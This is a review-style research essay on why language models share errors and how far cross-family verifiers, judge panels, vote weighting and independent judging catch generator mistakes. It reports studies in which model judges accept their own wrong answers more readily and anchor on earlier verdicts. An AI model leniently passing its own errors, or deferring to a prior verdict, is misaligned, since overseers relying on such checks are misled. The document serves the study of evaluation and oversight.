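Some apparent shared mistakes are actually grading errors. All four models Ding tested chose D on a question whose key says B, and Ding warns that some of the questions appear to be ambiguous or mislabeled. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which a panel of four models gave a unanimous answer that was marked wrong. On two of them, the models were right, but the grading program did not recognize the format of the answer. On a third, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram. The rest included genuine shared mistakes, such as leaving out details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

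Models share errors even when the labels are good. On a dataset of simple curated statements with almost no labeling errors, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' answers, compared with 0.24 on the noisiest dataset. These results do not show how much of the 2025 trend came from bad labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on criteria graded by level, model judges agreed more with one another than with human labels. The models might share a mistake, or the human raters might have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention.

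### Ambiguous questions and tempting options

Manrique and colleagues suggested a cause for each of the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two depended on a document that the models had not received, and one on a court ruling issued after their training data ended. One was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed doctrine, and one had contradictory answer options. In two others the correct answer was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a more specific option. These causes are expert judgments that were not tested. One test would be to supply the missing document or rewrite the options and see whether the models then answer correctly.

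Ding tested one effect of the format by shuffling the order of the options. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, rather than the 25% expected from an even split. Two models that both avoid D spread their wrong answers over fewer options, so those answers will match more often by chance. Ding's chance levels account for this, so they differ from one third.

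Tempting wrong options also cannot fully explain shared errors. Chen gave models the same 79 GPQA Diamond questions with and without the answer options. At least one model answered each question correctly with the options, but every model failed on 10 of the 79 without them. Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that models share, because at least one model will usually guess right. If ten models guess at random among four options, all ten will be wrong only 5.6% of the time.

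### Training

Overlapping training text may explain the shared mistakes, but this is still a conjecture. Ding lists shared biases from training data as one of several possible explanations. Tieman and Markou suspect that data, architectures and training methods have converged, but describe this as an intuition. Researchers could test the effect of overlapping text directly by training otherwise identical models on overlapping and on separate text, then comparing their mistakes.

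The same goes for training on other models' outputs, known as distillation. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid distillation, but one developer may still have trained on another's outputs. Kim and colleagues found extra agreement between models with the same base architecture, but this does not isolate the effect of distillation, because such models may also share a starting point or a design.

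There is somewhat more evidence about the effects of later training. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models trained to follow instructions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain the trend. A different architecture, Mamba, did not appear to be enough to make models more diverse.

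In the cleanest experiment, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model weights with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers matched one another more often with reasoning on, even on multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers were fixed. Reasoning can therefore make a single model's mistakes more consistent. It may not have the same effect across models. In the study of moral verdicts, agreement between the five models was almost the same with reasoning (0.79) as without it (0.78).

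## Does a verifier from another model family catch more errors?

Models from different developers share many mistakes, but a verifier from another family might still catch more of a generator's errors than the generator itself or a closely related model would. Whether it does depends on what it is judging and how good it is at the task.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a verifier improves the answers that get through. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and verifier gain is precision minus the generator's accuracy. If the generator is right with probability s, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

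$$\text{gain} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b} - s$$

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 82%. That is a gain of 22 points over the generator alone. If the verifier accepted 50% of the wrong answers, precision would be 73% and the gain 13 points. The gain also depends on the generator's accuracy. If the generator were right 90% of the time, the verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers would add only 6 points.

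In a test of the measure, generators kept answering until the verifier accepted, up to ten times. Across 144 pairings of 12 models, the predicted gain tracked the actual gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three. The prediction can still be too high when a generator's errors cluster on certain questions. Suppose the generator in the example is always right on half of the questions and right 20% of the time on the rest. Retrying until the verifier accepts raises accuracy on the harder half to only 43%, so overall accuracy is 71% instead of 82%.

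### Checking oneself, a relative and a stranger

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison used 21 post-trained models (models trained further after learning to predict text) from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each verifier reasoned about a question and a proposed answer, then replied "correct" or "incorrect".

Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. So stronger models were no better at improving their own answers by checking them.

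Differences in generator strength, rather than family ties, may explain part of this pattern. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, which leaves little room for improvement. Many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker, and their mistakes may be easier to spot. The averages do not control for the generator's accuracy, so they probably overstate what a developer would gain by replacing only the verifier.

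The study also compared how similar the models' solutions were, using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Both within and across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, gains fell as similarity rose, but within families they were too small to show a clear trend.

Training models to reason widened the difference. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did, and their gains from self-checking fell. Their gains on other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3. (This part of the study counts a base model and its post-trained version as two families, so "another family" includes some close relatives.)

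One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A second check by the same model may therefore find few remaining errors. With only four families compared, this explanation is plausible but untested.

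Checking helped most on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. A filled-in Sudoku grid, for example, is much easier to check than to produce. Recognizing a wrong answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as giving the right one, so a verifier with the same knowledge gap as the generator has no other way to notice the mistake.

### Why false agreement barely fell

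Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from changing families. They used two kinds of linear probe. A mass-mean probe separates true from false claims along the line between their average activations, and a logistic probe fits the boundary between them by logistic regression.

| | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation within a family | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Error correlation across families | 0.26 | 0.35 |
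| False agreement within a family | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| False agreement across families | 8.9% | 8.9% |

False agreement fell by about one percentage point across model families with mass-mean probes, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic probes. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest fall in correlation does little by itself to reduce it.

Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average, which made diversity look worse than it was. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families, while the one-point improvement with mass-mean probes remained. Among models of similar size, there was no significant difference with either probe. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered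 far more than whether they came from the same family.

Choosing the pair of models with the least correlated errors could backfire. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, that pair's models were less accurate, so the pair had 12.8% false agreement, compared with 6.3% for the best pair.

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues because the verifiers had different tasks. In Lu's experiments, every wrong answer came from the generator, and a closely related model may well reach the same answer by the same reasoning. In the other study, the false claims came from existing datasets, not from either model. That study also did not test anything equivalent to a model checking its own answers, which is where Lu's team found the smallest gains.

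The outcome measures also differ, but this explains less. False agreement is a share of all false claims, while verifier gain depends on which of one generator's answers the verifier accepts. With mass-mean probes, models in the three larger families accepted about 21% of false claims. A second model therefore accepted roughly 46% of the first model's errors if both came from the same family and 43% if they did not. The family effect on fixed claims is small even when measured as a share of the first model's errors.

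### Do models accept their own mistakes more readily?

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's leniency toward its own errors from its leniency in general. The study tested six open-weight models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

The researchers then had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had produced, about 20,000 answers. Each judgment took place in a fresh session, with no indication of which model had written the answer. A statistical model adjusted for verifiers that accept more answers overall and for generators whose errors all verifiers are more likely to accept.

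All six verifiers still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Because the comparison is between each model and the five others, it supports using a different model as the verifier but does not show how different that model has to be.

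This may happen because the verifier prefers answers written in its own style, or because it repeats the same mistake when it looks at the image. A preference for its own style should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, so Jin and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of each. On average, verifiers accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The 7-point difference was statistically significant for the group, but not for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

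The 10 points on correct answers may not reflect a stylistic preference either. A verifier that solves the question again will tend to reach its own earlier answer, and when that answer is correct, it is right to accept it.

Having a model solve a question again without seeing its first answer gives more direct evidence of whether it repeats its mistakes. In 1,503 cases where the first answer was wrong, the model gave the right answer only 8% of the time, and 76% of the time it gave an answer that repeated or was compatible with the original error. Recognizing its own style cannot explain this, because the model did not see its earlier text.

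### Self-preference

Earlier research focused on self-preference bias, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favor its own responses when it acts as a judge. The paper cites 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues on whether models recognize their own text. It examines response style and post-training data as factors that might be changed to reduce the bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that when capable models prefer their own answers, those answers are often better. But when a judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own. Having the judge reason at length first reduced this tendency.

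*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored its own texts an average of 0.86 points higher than other models' texts, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounding factors.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer more favorably than the rest of the panel did. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors even though it had the most negative bias in raw scores. This is possible because a strict judge can give all answers low scores, including its own, and still rank its own near the top.

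Rewriting answers in a neutral style might remove a verifier's preference for familiar wording, but it would not correct a wrong diagnosis, and a verifier that makes the same diagnosis will still accept the answer.

### Mistakes a model repeats every time

A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong top answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

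Methods that rely on disagreement among a model's own samples cannot detect self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, a method based on the spread of meanings among samples had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance.

A second model can help because it often doesn't share the first model's consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is much lower than the overlap between models on multiple-choice tests, but the criterion for a shared error is stricter here. The second model has to repeat the same mistake in open-ended answers, and the questions it gets right are included in the total, which lowers the percentage. The figure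 also doesn't show how often Llama would accept the wrong answer if it saw it.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn this difference into a warning signal that needs no labels. The verifier reads the generator's answer without writing anything, and the method records how probable the verifier finds each token (a word or part of a word). For an answer y of T tokens to a question x, cross-model perplexity is

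$$\text{CMP} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p_v$ is the verifier's probability for the next token. If the answer is one token long and the verifier gives it a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. At 1%, it is 100, which suggests that someone should look at the answer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct did little better than chance. On grade-school mathematics, perplexity reached only 0.62, perhaps because a wrong number in a fluent calculation doesn't raise it much. Having the verifier solve the problem and comparing the two answers reached 0.90, but this takes more computation.

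Low perplexity in the verifier doesn't show that an answer is correct, because the verifier may have the same gap in knowledge as the generator. For one pair of models on MMLU, the verifier's perplexity was about nine times as high when only the generator was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both were wrong. On trivia questions, Qwen-7B's perplexity was worse than chance at identifying Mistral-7B's errors (0.42), although Mistral's own uncertainty predicted them well (0.85).

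### When accuracy matters more than difference

A verifier from another model family helps only if it is good enough to find mistakes. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 verifiers on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded all 1,860 steps. Weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The paper's summary scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B, whose developer made none of the generators, accepted about 90% of the wrong steps. GPT-5 accepted at most about 21%, even though some of the solutions were its own.

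Error detection also depended on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, while all three models found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Since GPT-5 also struggled with Gemini's errors, Gemini probably missed them because they were harder to detect, rather than because it favored its own work.

Tan and colleagues compared size and family directly. They trained probes to detect the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, first from its own activations and then with help from a second model:

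| Second model | Family | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

Using a verifier from another family added about 0.01 at either size, while using a large verifier instead of a small one added about 0.03. The best verifier was both large and from another family.

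Capability also matters among verifiers that all differ from the generator. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), six arrangements in which a different model did the review caught 35–58% of factual errors. For errors that depended on the operational context, the two arrangements with top-tier reviewers caught 26–31%, and every other arrangement caught 9–18%.

The choice of verifier also depends on the task. Gorbett and Jana found that on MMLU, models of the same size from different families worked as well as much stronger verifiers. On open-ended trivia questions, a larger accuracy advantage made the verifier more useful. A same-size model from another family may also lack the fact needed to catch the error.

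If no better model is available, the same model can help by checking something narrower. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a verifier can compare several attempts, concentrate on one disputed claim, or look up evidence that the generator left out. Jin and colleagues built such a check for medical images. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagree, it writes a specific follow-up question about the image. A fresh session responds to the follow-up without seeing either answer, and the first answer stands only if this new observation supports it.

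This cut average false acceptance from 73% to 40% without a second model. But the same results imply that false rejection rose from about 16% to 38%, so much of the improvement came from accepting fewer outputs overall, both correct and incorrect.

That trade-off is why a verifier's false acceptance rate is not enough to choose by. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-s}{s}\cdot\dfrac{b}{a}}$$

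For a given generator, precision depends only on b/a, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers divided by the rate at which it accepts right ones. Suppose a related verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while an unrelated but weaker one accepts 80% and 35%. The unrelated verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, but its ratio is higher (0.44 against 0.42), so a slightly larger share of what it accepts is wrong. It also rejects four times as many right answers.

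Both rates have to be measured on the generator's own outputs. With 100 outputs known to be wrong, the margin of error on a false acceptance rate near 40% is about 10 percentage points, so telling two similar verifiers apart requires a larger sample.

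## What does a panel of different verifiers add?

A developer can run several verifiers and combine their verdicts. Kohli traces the appeal of such panels to Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which concerns majority votes between two options. If all voters have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and they err independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%.

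Independence means that once the true answer is fixed, one vote gives no information about another. With Y for the true answer and J₁ to Jₙ for the votes, the condition is

$$P(J_1,\dots,J_n \mid Y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(J_i \mid Y)$$

If voters make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. If each voter is right only 30% of the time, adding voters lowers the majority's accuracy at the same rate.

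A verifier can judge most outputs correctly but still catch fewer than half of the wrong ones, which are the only outputs that can be falsely accepted. Suppose 80% of outputs are correct, and each verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Each verifier is then right 84% of the time, but a majority vote of nine such verifiers would accept 73% of the wrong outputs, even if their errors were independent.

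### Is the panel better than its best member?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for panels of language models. Three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, compared answers with a reference, and the majority vote was the panel's verdict. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with those of human annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

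| Question set | GPT-4 alone | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The paper's main comparison is with GPT-4, a larger model outside the panel that cost seven to eight times as much to run. The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets. It was slightly ahead of its own best member on two sets and slightly behind on the third. GPT-4's weak result was partly due to the prompt, because telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

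A panel can be useful even if it only matches its best member, because a developer may not know which member that is. Here, the best member was Haiku on two sets of questions and Command R on the other. The panel was also more even-handed than GPT-3.5. On one set of questions, the gap between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

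Kohli's later test was less favorable. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets and simulated how accurate each panel would have been if its members had erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

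| Task | Panel | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges counted as 2.2 effective votes on the first task, and five of them would have counted as almost two. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the effective number, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

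Kohli estimated that human annotators would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks, about twice as many as the models. But Kohli simulated these human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, as if the annotators were interchangeable. Two people who shared a misunderstanding across items would therefore not show up as correlated. The human majority also defined the correct answer. People may well err more independently than models do, but this comparison probably overstates the difference.

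Adding more models changes little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three language tasks and found that the panel amounted to only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Choosing members for their differences helped slightly. Starting with the five or seven most accurate models and replacing one or two with weaker models that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose the replacements using the same items they used for scoring, so part of the gain may be luck.

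### Votes between models that answer questions

Votes on answers show the same pattern. A majority vote of Manrique and colleagues' 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

The vote did beat the models' average accuracy of about 75%, so how good the panel looks depends on the comparison. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, and including the weak models would have done little harm. But the models often chose the same wrong option, so the weaker ones could outvote the best.

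Chen measured how much any such combination could gain. Its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions that every member gets wrong.

| | Mathematics | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 |
| Problems | 330 | 63 |
| Every model wrong | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% |

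The figure for programming is based on only five problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%. In both subjects, a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would score 10 or 11 points higher than the best model.

In Chen's tests on a smaller pool of 15 models, practical methods recovered almost none of the possible gain. A program trained to pick a model for each question captured 9% of that gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. GPT-5 mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best overall model. Across all 455 possible groups of three models, a majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on a mix of easier benchmarks, and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro.

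Voting did help when the models were about equally accurate. Chen compared a vote among three different models of similar accuracy with a vote among three answers from the single best model. The three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data. Diversity is therefore worth having, but adding much weaker models to get it can lower accuracy overall.

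Chen's models produced answers instead of judging them, so these percentages do not apply to panels of verifiers. But panels have a similar limit, because no way of counting votes can single out a wrong output that every verifier accepts.

### How many rejections should it take?

A panel's voting rule sets how many verifiers must object before the panel rejects an output. The invented example below has five verifiers, each of which accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. It assumes that the verifiers err independently on correct outputs. For wrong outputs, one column also assumes independent errors. The other assumes that 20% of wrong outputs fool all five verifiers and that each verifier independently accepts 12.5% of the rest, so each still accepts 30% of wrong outputs overall.

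| Rule | Objections needed | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted (independent errors) | Wrong outputs accepted (shared errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any veto | 1 | 41% | 0.2% | 20.0% |
| Two vetoes | 2 | 8% | 3% | 20.1% |
| Majority | 3 | 1% | 16% | 21.3% |
| One acceptance is enough | 5 | 0.001% | 83% | 59.0% |

Letting any member veto is the same as requiring unanimous acceptance. With independent errors, this rule nearly eliminates false acceptance, but the panel rejects two in five correct outputs. With shared errors, the panel rejects the same share of correct outputs and still accepts most of the wrong ones it would accept by majority vote. Moving from a majority to any veto then lowers false acceptance by about one percentage point and raises false rejection by 40. Requiring two vetoes would be a sensible compromise if the errors were independent, but it barely helps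 when they are shared.

A veto can help when panel members are too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that a majority vote of 14 models caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Rejecting any output that at least four models vetoed raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid outputs. But it also accepted most invalid outputs, which the paper attributes to the biases of the individual models.

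A developer can also use unanimity to decide which verdicts a person should check. On Kohli's first task, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 90.9% of those labels were right. The panel's verdict was right on 63.1% of the rest. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent, in which case only about 0.02% would have been wrong. A person who checked every split verdict would have read 681 pairs and still missed the 29 errors among the unanimous ones.

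### Weighting the votes

A developer who has some outputs with known labels can estimate how often each verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs, and weight its votes accordingly. If a verifier accepts a share a of correct outputs and a share b of wrong ones, its acceptance adds log(a/b) to the evidence that an output is correct, and its rejection adds log((1−a)/(1−b)), which is negative for a useful verifier. The developer adds these terms to the log odds, before any checks, that the output is correct, and accepts it if the total is above zero. If the verifiers' errors are independent, this rule makes the fewest mistakes overall.

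For the verifiers in the table, each acceptance adds 1.10 to the total and each rejection subtracts 1.95. Rejections count for more because these verifiers rarely reject correct outputs. If half of all outputs are correct, two rejections outweigh three acceptances, so the best rule is two vetoes. If 80% are correct, the starting odds add 1.39 and the best rule is a majority. A developer who considers false acceptance worse than false rejection can require a higher total.

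Weighting can make use of bad judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that a judge that is right 30% of the time on a two-way choice is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the formula gives it a negative weight, which reverses its votes. In tests on four benchmarks, Li used labeled examples to turn the judges' votes into probabilities, and keeping all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. Without that step, dropping weak judges sometimes made the verdicts more accurate.

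These weights still treat the judges' errors as independent. Three copies of one verifier would each get full weight, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. On Kohli's first task, weighting judges by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

### Can the calculation allow for shared errors?

A more elaborate calculation also estimates which judges tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets. For votes J of 0 or 1 and a true label y, it sets

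$$P(J \mid Y=y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

Each judge's h reflects how readily it votes 1 when the true label is y. Each pair's W is positive if the two judges vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies suggest. If the W values are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the estimated weights now account for redundancy. If they differ, the best rule also has a term for each pair. Two judges that mostly accept together when an output is wrong would then provide less evidence jointly than their separate votes suggest.

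Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring this dependence can cause errors that no number of judges will remove, even if each judge is better than chance. In their example, the judges vote almost unanimously on items with one label, usually for the right answer but sometimes for the wrong one. Their votes are more mixed on items with the other label. A rule that assumes independence treats a nearly unanimous wrong vote as overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer. But such agreement occurs only on items with the first label, so a rule that accounts for this pattern correctly assigns that label whichever way the judges voted.

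In the experiments, six judges assessed whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. The methods estimated their weights from the votes alone, without labels.

| Task | Equal votes | Weights assuming independence | Same dependence for both labels | Different dependence for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
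| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The most flexible method gained 8 to 10 points over a simple majority vote, which is a large improvement. But the results don't include a comparison with the best of the six judges, and in other studies the best single judge often beat the majority. The method also needed 1,000 to 3,000 items to estimate the patterns.

Kohli's results for other methods were weaker. The best stable method recovered about 11% of the accuracy lost to dependence. Weights based on the judges' correlations recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, models hidden influences shared by several judges. Kohli cites it as reducing aggregation error by up to 25%, which could lower a 20% error rate to 15%. Kohli did not test CARE but argues that such methods face the same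 limit as the others.

All of these methods work only if shared errors leave some trace in the votes. If they leave none, the developer needs labels or a checker that does not make the same mistake.

### Does a different kind of model help?

A panel could include a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Language models usually reason in words before they judge, so it seems plausible that the two kinds make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. They compared each with three inexpensive language models on criteria from seven benchmarks with human judgments.

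The decision models were good substitutes for the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The language models were disappointing as a second opinion because they repeated most of the Decider's most confident errors, as they did Jev's. Where the Decider was most confident and wrong, 86.5% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 48% expected from independent errors.

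The researchers then simulated a cascade, in which the decision model judges every item and passes the ones it is least confident about to a language model. A cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model keeps and correctly judges some items that the language model would get wrong. With inexpensive language models as the second stage, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even though the researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the test data, which favors the cascade. Panels that pooled the verdicts did not significantly beat the most accurate judge either.

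The exception was a set of essays by English learners. The Decider gave the same grade as the human raters 47% of the time, while the language models did so 14% to 30% of the time. A cascade that started with the Decider beat its language-model fallback by 17 points. But the Decider alone did better than the cascade when asked for a score instead of a choice of grade, so the gain came from replacing the language model with a better judge.

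The two kinds of model may also have more in common than their outputs suggest. The Decider is a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the language models in the comparison, is from the same series as Sol. Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data. Choosing a checker with a different output format is therefore a weak way to get different errors, and a developer would do better to look at where the checker's knowledge comes from.

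### Why each verifier should judge alone

Even verifiers with different weaknesses stop being independent if they see one another's verdicts. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured this effect by giving judges uninformative scores. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the passing mark.

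Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included a failing score and an attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average grade fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. The experiment can't separate the effects of the score and the attempt number because the prompt added both at once. It also used only failing scores, so it doesn't show whether a high score would make a judge accept more wrong outputs.

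A second experiment used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories for a compliance system. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it classified the messages without seeing the older model's labels, but only 11.3% when the prompt included them. Its agreement with the wrong labels rose from 66% to 82%. In a two-stage check, this extra agreement would look like confirmation that the labels were right.

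Seeing a wrong label also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. The researchers supplied a wrong label for each of the other 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had been right on 167 of these without the label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.2%).

Telling the judge to ignore the earlier result did not work reliably. With such a warning, GPT-4.1 was equally accurate on the 219 messages with and without the wrong label. But when GPT-4.1 graded a text with a similar warning, the earlier score still lowered its grade about as much as it had without the warning. The simplest protection is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt and combine the votes only after every verifier has finished.

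## Do programs written by different models fail on different inputs?

Developers can compare the results of different programs, whereas a panel of model judges can only vote on opinions about a piece of work. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several authors write programs to the same specification (N is the number of programs). Every program runs on every input, and the system uses the majority result. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

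The method was rarely used because each extra program cost about as much as the first. Language models have removed most of that cost, but the method still depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

The best-known test of independence dates from 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program in Pascal. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, checked a set of radar points against 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

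Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from the reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

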